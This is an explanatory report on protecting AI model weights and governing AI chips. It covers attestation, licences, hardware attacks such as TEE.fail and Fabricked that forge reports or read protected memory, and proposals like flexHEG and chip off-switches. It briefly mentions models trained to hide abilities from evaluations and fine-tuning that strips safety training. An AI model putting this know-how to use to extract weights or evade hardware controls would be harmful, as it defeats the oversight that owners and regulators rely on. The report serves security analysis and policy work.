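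*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a version that uses an online licensing server. Like a key broker, the server checks the device's attestation report before issuing a licence. The licence contains the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only that device's security hardware can read it. A copied licence fails on another device because the licence names the original hardware. Vinjam has patent applications pending on several parts of the wider system.

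The proposal accepts a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave as the security hardware. Either can protect a key, but the decrypted weights still end up in ordinary memory. The licence would stop someone from copying the file to another tablet, but it would not stop an administrator who can read that memory from copying the weights. To prevent that, the same hardware has to protect both the key and the calculation.

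A licence can apply to the chip instead of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that slow down or stop without a signed licence. The licence sets how much computing the chip may do and can name the device it is for. The chip verifies the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. Because the licence limits computing instead of time, the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but it does need a counter that the operator can't reset.

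One licensed device might still run many copies of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists hardware that allows only one copy to run as a possible defence against large-scale secret use. If a licence is strictly tied to one device and the hospital's tablet breaks, the doctors have to wait for the model's owner to issue a new licence for the replacement.

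## How has the hardware protection failed?

A key broker or a device-bound licence is only as reliable as the attestation report it depends on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers forged these reports on current server processors, read memory that the hardware should have protected, and found ways to divert attested connections to the wrong machine. Each attack broke a different assumption, and the model's owner needs to know which, because firmware can fix some of the flaws but others will last as long as the hardware.

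### Devices on the memory bus

Three attacks from 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the server's main board. The attacker has to open the server to install it.

| Attack | Intel and AMD servers affected | What the interposer does | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Records encrypted memory traffic | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes |
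| Battering RAM | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon and AMD servers with SEV-SNP, both with DDR4 memory | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | Low, according to its discoverers |
| TEE.fail | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5, with the newer DDR5 memory | Records encrypted memory traffic | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes |

WireTap's cost and both times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses enclaves in a blockchain network. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same.

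The processor encrypts protected data before writing it to the modules, so a recording should reveal nothing. But as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), current servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a program writes a secret to one address bit by bit, and 0 always becomes 5e while 1 becomes b3. Someone who records 5e, b3, b3, 5e can see which bits are equal without the key, and needs to know only one of them to read the rest.

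Software that signs attestation reports has a similar weakness. It processes a secret number a few bits at a time and fetches a table entry for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues recognised these entries by their encrypted form and recovered an Intel signing key after watching the processor sign once.

Intel's older SGX chips for PCs avoided this problem by encrypting data differently at every write. Chuang and colleagues say the server design dropped this to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. It also removed the checks that would have detected altered or replayed memory. Battering RAM exploits the same predictable encryption, but redirects memory traffic instead of only recording it. A confidential virtual machine normally stops the host's software from swapping pages of its memory, but this doesn't stop a device in the memory slot.

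With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report, even for programs running with no protection. The server they took the key from had all of Intel's security updates. According to the forum post, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. An owner relies on the confidential virtual machine to check that the attestation report was signed by the GPU the virtual machine is using. If the virtual machine's own report is false, the owner can't know whether that check took place. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own GPU, and ran language model software outside any protection.

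### A threat model that trusts the building

Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigation. Intel also indicated to the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, can't fix the memory encryption.

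Both companies do present memory encryption as a defence against someone who reads the memory chips. Someone who removes a chip and reads it once sees a single snapshot, which reveals little even under deterministic encryption. An interposer records the same addresses repeatedly, and the repetition reveals the secret.

The makers' position is reasonable when a customer rents a server from a cloud company. A large cloud company has its own reasons to keep strangers and dishonest employees away from its servers. The forum post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres.

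None of this helps an owner whose adversary is the hospital. The hospital owns the building, employs the guards and can close the server room for an afternoon. If the maker leaves physical security to the operator, the owner is relying on its adversary to protect its secrets. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks, which had adopted enclaves to avoid having to trust operators. Even when AWS installs and runs the machines for a closed model, they are in the customer's building, where staff may be able to reach them.

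Makers sometimes respond to attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a way to run unauthorised code on the processor's security component. Like TEE.fail, the attack requires physical access. AMD considers it outside its threat model but released new firmware as an additional layer of defence. This was possible because the flaw was in the firmware, while TEE.fail exploits circuits that nobody can change after manufacture.

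### Control of the host's firmware

An operator can sometimes break the hardware protection without opening the server. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, defeated AMD's SEV-SNP using only software on the host. They assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server, as a hospital's administrators do on their own machines. AMD's design treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack.

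The weakness was in the connections that carry data between the processor's cores, its memory and other devices. At start-up, untrusted firmware configures some of these connections, and AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory. Schlüter and colleagues misdirected the security processor's data so that it never reached the table. The server still reported a successful start, but the table no longer kept the host out of confidential virtual machines.

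The researchers could then read and change protected memory, forge attestation reports, and put a virtual machine into debug mode undetected. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100%. The attack requires expertise but no special equipment.

AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and released firmware for three generations of server processors that November and December. It published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* in April 2026, giving the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. AMD describes the flaw as a risk to integrity, but Schlüter and colleagues could also read protected memory, so the description understates the danger to an owner's weights.

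This fix shows how attestation can help after a failure. AMD's notice gives the firmware version that a repaired server's attestation report should contain, so the owner can release the key only to servers whose reports show that version. According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), AMD's processors derive their signing key partly from the firmware version. A server with old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to pass as a repaired one. Checking the version doesn't protect weights that a hospital has already copied.

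Fabricked was not the only software attack on SEV-SNP in 2026:

- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, used the same internal connections to trick the security processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.
- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, manipulated the stack pointer, which a program uses to keep track of its temporary data, inside a protected virtual machine.

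Intel's processors are not necessarily safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's equivalent of the connections that Fabricked misuses, but found it infeasible because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented.

The host can also attack through the tables it gives a virtual machine at start-up to describe the hardware. These tables contain small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs. The forum post describes an attack called BadAML, in which the host puts malicious code in the tables and gains access to private memory. The owner can guard against this by requiring a measurement of the tables as well as the software. Intel's start-up firmware for TDX can record this measurement if the operator configures it correctly, but the owner also needs to know which value to expect.

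### Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

An attestation report can be genuine and still come from the wrong machine. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, normally requires a server to prove its name with a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols that send attestation evidence in place of this certificate, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard. The evidence shows what software a server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave.

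Diversion does little harm if the other server is equally secure. But an attacker who has broken into one enclave can divert connections to it from anywhere. At the hospital, a doctor's tablet might send a scan to what seems to be the licensed server but is actually a machine whose memory the attacker is reading.

Even when the client checks the server's name, relay attacks can still make it accept evidence from a different machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found such attacks in a protocol already corrected to prevent diversion. They analysed seven ways to tie the evidence to a connection during TLS's opening exchange and judged them all insecure. They recommend performing the attestation after that exchange and tying it to a secret that the two sides then share.

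One affected product was Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines. The draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and in September another supplier, Privasys, switched to performing attestation after the exchange. Sardar and colleagues believe that systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems were still vulnerable that month. In a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that an extensive outside security review of Meta's system had missed the problem.

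The relay attack needs a temporary private key from the protected machine, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) explains. Sakurai argues that, with a well-designed protocol, an attacker needs physical access to get this key, but he sets aside bugs in the protected software. Sardar and colleagues add that a faulty random number generator could make the key predictable. AMD's Zen 5 processors had a flaw that sometimes produced insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. The researchers acknowledge that this flaw does not prove anyone could have broken a particular attested connection.

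They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The flaw in Cocos AI scored 7.5 out of 10, and Fabricked scored 5.9. But TEE.fail has no score because the makers treat physical attacks as out of scope, so the comparison is a poor guide to which flaw is more dangerous for a model's owner.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that works with existing applications and certificates. It checks that the server's temporary key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

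### Side channels: keys leak more easily than weights

TEE.fail is a side channel, since it reveals secrets through patterns in encrypted data. AMD had already tried to stop this type of leak on Zen 5 by hiding a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software, but an interposer can still read it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's code takes the same time whatever the key is, which protects it against timing attacks but not this one.

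The same method would probably work poorly on the weights. It relies on data that has only a few possible values and that the program uses repeatedly. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so each block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. The weights also don't change while the model runs. This kind of side channel is a greater danger to the short keys that unlock the model.

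### Why one broken machine is enough

A hospital that extracted an Intel attestation key from its own server could sign a false report that describes the owner's approved executor and includes the key broker's latest nonce. The certificates would lead to Intel, and the broker couldn't distinguish the signature from one made by the hardware, so it would release the decryption key to an ordinary program. A Weight Custody Manifest wouldn't help, because the forged report could contain whatever measurements the manifest requires.

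The maker or the owner can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. A hospital that steals a key by attacking a server in its own building has no reason to report the theft.

The damage also spreads beyond one customer, because every customer normally receives the same weights. Chuang and colleagues showed the same problem in Secret Network, a blockchain system whose operators all kept one shared master key in their enclaves. They extracted a private key from one operator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. This broke confidentiality across the whole network, even though the other operators' machines were intact.

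The risk grows quickly with the number of customers. If there is a 1% chance that someone extracts the weights from a given customer's server in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *N* customers is

1 − 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>

The chance of at least one leak is 1% with one customer, 63% with 100 and more than 99% with 500. The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but customers often have the same hardware with the same flaws. A thief can also become a customer by buying a licence.

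The forum post contrasts this with integrity, which benefits from more operators. If several hospitals ran the same model on the same scan, a single honest one could expose a false result. But each additional hospital that holds the weights is another place they can leak from.

### Trusted premises and lists of known machines

An owner can respond to physical attacks by releasing weights only to buildings it trusts. This works well if the model runs at a cloud company, but it excludes the hospital's own server room. It also leaves the owner exposed to legal orders. According to the forum post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The post suggests that an order to a chip maker might even yield processor keys, but calls this speculation.

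The owner needs to confirm that a machine is in the trusted building, which ordinary attestation can't do. According to the forum post, someone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. Reports from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro do include a signature from the cloud company.

Several systems add such a signature to other hardware. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation records the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for each one. A verifier checks the normal attestation report first, then confirms that it contains the same identifier as the certificate. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests with SGX and TDX. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker.

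A stolen signing key doesn't defeat this check by itself. The maker's certificate ties each key to its processor, so a thief who extracts a key from a second-hand server can't use it to impersonate a listed server. The owner's list of licensed processors also blocks forged reports from any machine not on it.

It wouldn't stop a hospital from attacking the server on the list. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for securing those machines. A certificate that the hospital signed for its own server would therefore give the model's owner no useful information. Even a certificate signed by the owner would show only that the owner recognised the processor, and someone could have opened the server since.

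Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but cover only SGX and TDX. According to the forum post, an SGX factory reset gives a machine a new identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. An owner could use this to recover a server whose key might have leaked, if the owner trusted whoever performed the reset. AMD has a signing key that identifies a cloud company, but Sakurai finds no clear way for other organisations to use it.

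### Proofs of location

Data Center Execution Assurance, a proposal from 2025, links a confidential virtual machine to a TPM on the same server. The cloud company certifies the TPM, so a verifier can confirm that the virtual machine is running on the company's hardware. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's weaknesses, including timing attacks that need no physical access. It is also slower, with each TPM report taking about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

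The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Human witnesses visit a site to confirm that a provider controls a particular machine, and new entries need a majority vote of the members. According to the forum post, these visits were the only level of checking in operation, and continuous monitoring was only planned. Visiting every processor also doesn't scale well. For a locked model, a visit would have to establish more than location, because somebody could fit an interposer without moving the server from the hospital's basement.

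Every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could operate a machine or began to do so without waiting for a complete solution, so a valid attestation report was not enough by itself to be accepted as an operator.

### Enclosures and better memory encryption

A tamper-evident seal would show the model's owner that somebody had opened the server, but only at the next inspection. An attack that takes 15 minutes could have stolen the weights long before then. An enclosure that erased the keys as soon as someone opened it would be much more useful. Banks already keep keys in small devices that do this. A server with eight GPUs would be harder to enclose, because it needs powerful cooling and technicians must be able to replace failed parts.

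Some researchers are trying to make the chip itself resist tampering. The forum post describes signing hardware that recreates its key from tiny physical variations in the chip instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The project is due to take four years. It would also need better memory encryption, because TEE.fail gets the key from memory while software is using it.

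Better encryption would remove the weakness behind all three interposer attacks. It needs a fresh value for every write, so that the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice. It also needs an integrity check, so that the processor detects altered data, and a protected record of the latest version, so that an attacker can't put old data back. Fresh values alone would defeat the recording attacks in WireTap and TEE.fail, but stopping an interposer that redirects traffic also requires the other two measures.

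These checks take up memory and time. If a design kept an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of protected memory would need another 125 GB for the counters alone. The processor would also have to read and verify the counters as it used the data. Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX partly because of its performance. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

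If chips with stronger encryption arrive, an owner can set its key broker to release keys only to those chips. Attackers could then no longer use keys stolen from older servers to unlock new models, but customers would have to replace their hardware first.

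## Should computers refuse to run models without a safety certificate?

A sealed container lets a model run only on approved machines. This protects a model whose owner has packaged it, but not one that its developer has published openly or whose weights someone has already extracted. Suppose a technician at the hospital downloads an open model, trains away its safety behaviour and starts it on one of the hospital's GPUs. The model needs no key, so nothing stops the technician from running it. Some researchers have therefore proposed computers that run only models with a safety certificate. Unlike sealed containers, these could restrict models whose makers do not cooperate.

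### The case for machines that refuse

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about people who would deliberately run dangerous AI systems. He thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments might therefore require computers to check every program's safety properties before running it, and to reject programs that lack them.

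At first, the computer could check for a signature from an authorised software producer, as many web browsers already do. Eventually, each program would come with a proof that it is safe, which the hardware would check. Russell's computers would run only programs shown to be safe, whereas today's run any program not known to be malicious. He called this change "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that work only on the new machines.

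A list of forbidden model files would be easy to evade, because changing one weight very slightly gives the file a different hash and leaves the model's behaviour almost the same. A list of approved models avoids this problem, but every new version needs approval, even if the only change is harmless fine-tuning.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) define provably compliant hardware as hardware that checks a formal set of rules before it acts. Such a GPU would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance. They compare the scheme to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically. They want similar checks in other machines, including drones and the machines that make DNA, so that someone using AI to plan a biological attack would be blocked at several stages.

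Proponents rely on proof mainly because no AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they didn't trust, as long as they trusted the checker. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely difficult. A checker for Metamath, a language for mathematical proofs, takes only about 300 lines of code.

### How a program carries a proof

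George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the late 1990s. Whoever runs the program sets a safety policy, and the programmer supplies a proof that the program follows it. The computer checks the proof against the program's instructions before running it.

Suppose the policy allows a program to read only memory locations 1000 to 1099. This program adds up the 100 numbers stored there:

1. Set *i* and the total to 0.
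2. If *i* is 100, stop.
3. Add the number in location 1000 + *i* to the total.
4. Increase *i* by 1 and return to line 2.

The programmer attaches the claim that *i* is always between 0 and 100 when the program reaches line 2. The proof has three parts:

- The claim is true the first time, because *i* starts at 0.
- The program reaches line 3 only if *i* is not 100. So *i* is then between 0 and 99, and the program reads a location between 1000 and 1099.
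- Line 4 raises *i* to a number between 1 and 100, so the claim is still true when the program returns to line 2.

The computer can confirm each part without running the program. If an attacker changes the 100 in line 2 to 101, the second part fails, because *i* could then be 100 at line 3 and the program would read location 1100. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program, so a stolen signing key wouldn't help the attacker.

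Proofs about larger programs take much more work. Tegmark and Omohundro say that proving the important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, took "gargantuan effort". They expect AI to make such proofs much easier.

### From a memory limit to a safe model

The owner of a sealed container could use the same method to prove that the executor never reads the wrong memory or opens a network connection. But the proof would hold for any weights the executor loaded, and a model that gives dangerous advice can use the same sequence of multiplications as a harmless one.

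A proof that the model itself is safe would need a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer, which nobody has, and would have to cover every possible prompt. Russell told the Senate that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence.

Russell answered this objection by starting with narrower requirements. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he proposed that developers prove their systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Some of these are much easier to prove than others. If the executor can't use the network or write files, the model can't copy itself to another machine, whatever its weights are. But whether a statement defames someone depends on facts about that person, which are not in the program.

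Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look far too messy for formal proof. A GPU that ran only programs with a proof of safe behaviour would therefore reject today's language models, including those from careful developers. Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. They expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Their plan depends on replacing today's language models with ordinary programs, and nobody has shown that such programs could match them.

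Even if AI became better at finding proofs, someone would still have to decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this specification, with AI helping to make it complete. A correct specification still covers only the parts of the world it describes. For example, a program might send only ordinary requests to a database on the internet and still trigger an unknown fault in it. A proof about the program could not rule this out without an accurate description of the database.

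For existing models, a safety certificate would have to be a signed statement that the model had passed certain tests. Somebody would have to choose the tests and issue the certificates, and Russell hoped proofs would make that kind of licensing authority unnecessary.

### A processor that guards the processor

The most detailed design for enforcing such rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

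The enclosure would also contain the AI chip's memory, so an attacker could no longer simply fit a recording device between the processor and memory, as researchers did in TEE.fail.

Guarantee processors would give each other signed "receipts" for the work they had done. If three devices contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to training a model, one of them could combine the receipts and certify that the total was below 10<sup>23</sup>. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the exact total or any details of the model.

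Petrie and colleagues also describe private evaluations and rules about which models a device may run. Together, these could enforce a safety certificate as follows:

1. A testing body sends its questions, encrypted, to a flexHEG device that holds the model.
2. The device runs the test and signs the score together with a hash of the weights. The testers don't see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions.
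3. If the score is good enough, a regulator signs a certificate for that hash.
4. When the hospital loads a model, its guarantee processor hashes the weights and looks for a matching certificate. If there is none, it blocks the model.

This would be better evidence than a developer's signed claim about a score, because the hardware would confirm that the test used those weights, but it wouldn't show that the test was good. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design evaluations that work even when a developer has trained the model to hide its abilities.

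The guarantee processor also can't detect why someone is using a model. Searching a computer system for security flaws involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Certificates for workloads

A GPU multiplies tables of numbers, which could be a model's weights or part of a weather forecast. A lock that blocks uncertified models therefore needs some way to recognise an AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes workload certificates, for which the operator first declares whether a job is training a model or running one, and where in memory the weights and other data will be. The hardware then produces a record that an inspector can check. An operator might evade this by connecting chips that keep records to others that don't, or by using a main processor set up to send instructions that nobody logs.

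A stricter version is workload approval, in which a chip runs a job only if an outside verifier has approved it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take two to five years. The verifier might need extensive access to the developer's algorithms, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give. Another option is to limit chips to approved functions, for example by blocking training that uses more than 16 GPUs at once.

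A certificate could also accompany each answer, stating which input, weights and protected hardware produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found academic designs for such certificates but no commercial product. Some AI companies sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning, but these signatures don't cover the whole process from input to answer. Such a certificate is only a record, so it prevents a dangerous run only if some other part of the system won't work without it.

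### Licences that run out

Some proposals make the chip itself stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the chip should stop by default because an authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block produces a new random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block verifies the licence and adds to its stored usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts the calculations that pass through it.

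An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts each block at up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. He doubts that such small blocks would have enough room for defences against side channels and deliberately caused faults.

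Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features, so the commercial idea is not new. Ansari describes a similar proposal in which a GPU would slow to 1% of its normal speed once its licence expired.

These licences control only whether a chip may work, so a hospital with a valid licence could run any model until the allowance ran out. To enforce a safety certificate, the authority would also need to approve workloads or have trustworthy records of what the chip had been doing.

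### What people have built

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, built a working demonstration with the French company Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" who leases a valuable model to a "borrower". The model runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's machine. The custodian receives reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model, and can shut it down with a switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute suggests that a country could lease advanced models to its allies this way.

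The partners published the code and based it on BlindAI, an existing program that an outside security firm had audited. They warned that the demonstration was not ready for general use because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and still needed protection from certain hardware attacks. The institute presents this sealed container as a tool for governing AI, but the borrower's computer would still run any other model without a certificate.

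| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A leased model with an off-switch | A public demonstration on Intel processors | Speed and stronger protection against hardware attacks |
| Proof-carrying code | Working methods for limited properties of programs | A formal definition of a safe model |
| A certificate for each answer | Academic designs | A commercial product |
| Chips with expiring licences | Circuit designs and commercial licences for processor features | A working AI chip with a tamper-resistant lock |
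| flexHEG | A detailed design and some reusable parts | A complete prototype |

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in April 2026. He rated flexHEG, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Simpler measures, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies refusing customers, were already usable. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

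Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to get them into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total. One of his reasons for caution is that confidential GPUs can't yet work together, but Asad and Grunseid's tests have since shown that they can. A safety-certificate lock would have to govern the computing used to run models, and Ansari points out that most of these mechanisms are designed for training models and that nobody has worked out a comprehensive way to govern running them.

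### What governments require

US legislators have concentrated on where chips are. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in late 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the act becoming law. The mechanism would have to be able to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chips, and could be as simple as periodic inspections. The passage she quotes does not require chips to check models.

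A chip could also prove its approximate location by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

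The Chip Security Act could still lead to more ambitious controls on chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, came closer to requiring sealed containers. It would have required some data centres abroad to protect the weights of export-controlled models even from employees with physical access. The government withdrew it that May. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers to report how much computing they used for training, without an independent technical check. These governments can't yet verify that figure, so they are a long way from verifying a model's safety on every chip.

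### Old chips and open models

A lock on new chips wouldn't affect the ones already in use. Gomes replies that rules can work without covering everything at once. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed years for the transition. If every new AI chip had a lock, unlocked chips' share of the world's computing power would gradually shrink.

If total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only about 6% of it after four years. But they could still run as many models as they do now, so their shrinking share helps only with models that need more computing power than they can supply. Smaller models often run on ordinary computers. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could probably govern only the most computing-intensive AI.

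Open models are already on many machines. Russell proposed that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This would work only with cooperative users, because anyone with white-box access can delete the code. Computers that run only registered models could make deletion pointless, but older computers would still run the altered copies.

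Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may make matters worse. Many countries don't have the chips to train advanced models, so open weights are one of their few ways to build their own AI systems. Users who lose access may turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers or unofficial copies, which are harder to supervise. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. He also notes that researchers used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safety training, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

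This evidence shows that people evade restrictions and that closed models have weaknesses too, but it doesn't establish that restrictions increase the total risk. We can't learn from it how many people would have misused open models without the restrictions. Gomes calls the effect conditional and accepts that limits can reduce some risks.

One proposal would start with hardware rules much milder than requiring a safety certificate. Chips would record large training runs, tie each copy of a very capable model to approved hardware, and report regularly to an oversight body. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but keep working. Air-gapped sites could renew a licence by physical delivery. These rules would make AI easier to monitor, but they wouldn't stop a hospital technician from running a small open model.

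FlexHEG could do more for powerful models that developers have yet to train. The training hardware could create the sealed container itself by encrypting the finished weights so that only other approved devices could read them. If the authorities had required this encryption before training began, the requirement would also bind a developer who wanted to publish the weights.

### Who would control the certificates?

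A safety lock gives power to whoever issues certificates. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its own scans would need permission to run the result on its own computer. A government could refuse certificates to political opponents, or a large AI company could lobby for tests that only large companies can afford.

People made a similar complaint about trusted computing in the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies were promoting security chips and remote attestation for PCs. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because the machine could obey outside companies instead of its owner. Supporters replied that people could leave the security chip switched off, but a compulsory safety lock would remove that choice.

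In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. It would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it report any software state they chose. Malware couldn't do this, so attestation would still help to detect intruders, but outside companies could no longer use it against the owner. Owner override would also defeat a sealed container, which has to limit the hospital's control over its own computer so that the hospital can't falsely report that it is running the approved executor.

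Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control of computing could lead to serious abuse. They suggest opening the design to inspection and requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also describe a version that only verifies claims, without blocking anything. Gomes adds public logs of every decision, rules that expire unless renewed, and a formal role for civil society groups.

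Joint approval would make it harder for one government to misuse the lock, but it wouldn't protect people from a restriction that all the governments wanted. The original plan for flexHEG tried to prevent this with permanent limits on future rules. Petrie and colleagues now consider that infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody can yet define precisely enough what counts as a hidden off-switch or a demand for private information. FlexHEG chips could also stop working unless they received a software update every few months, so whoever signed the updates could disable the chips by not signing one.

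Countries that import chips have their own reason to object, because a foreign government might be able to switch off their computers. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, though he thinks research could make it work technically.

### Could the lock hold against a government?

The lock would also have to withstand people determined to break it. Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle stop companies that only want to avoid fees or reporting. Well-funded criminals could physically attack individual chips. Governments have laboratories that can examine and alter a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a government secretly adding a weakness during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

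He concludes that the aim should be to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras, instead of trying to prevent it entirely. Detection suits a treaty that limits large training runs, because such runs can take months and need thousands of chips, which gives inspectors time to discover a violation. It is less useful for protecting weights, which a thief could copy long before the next inspection.

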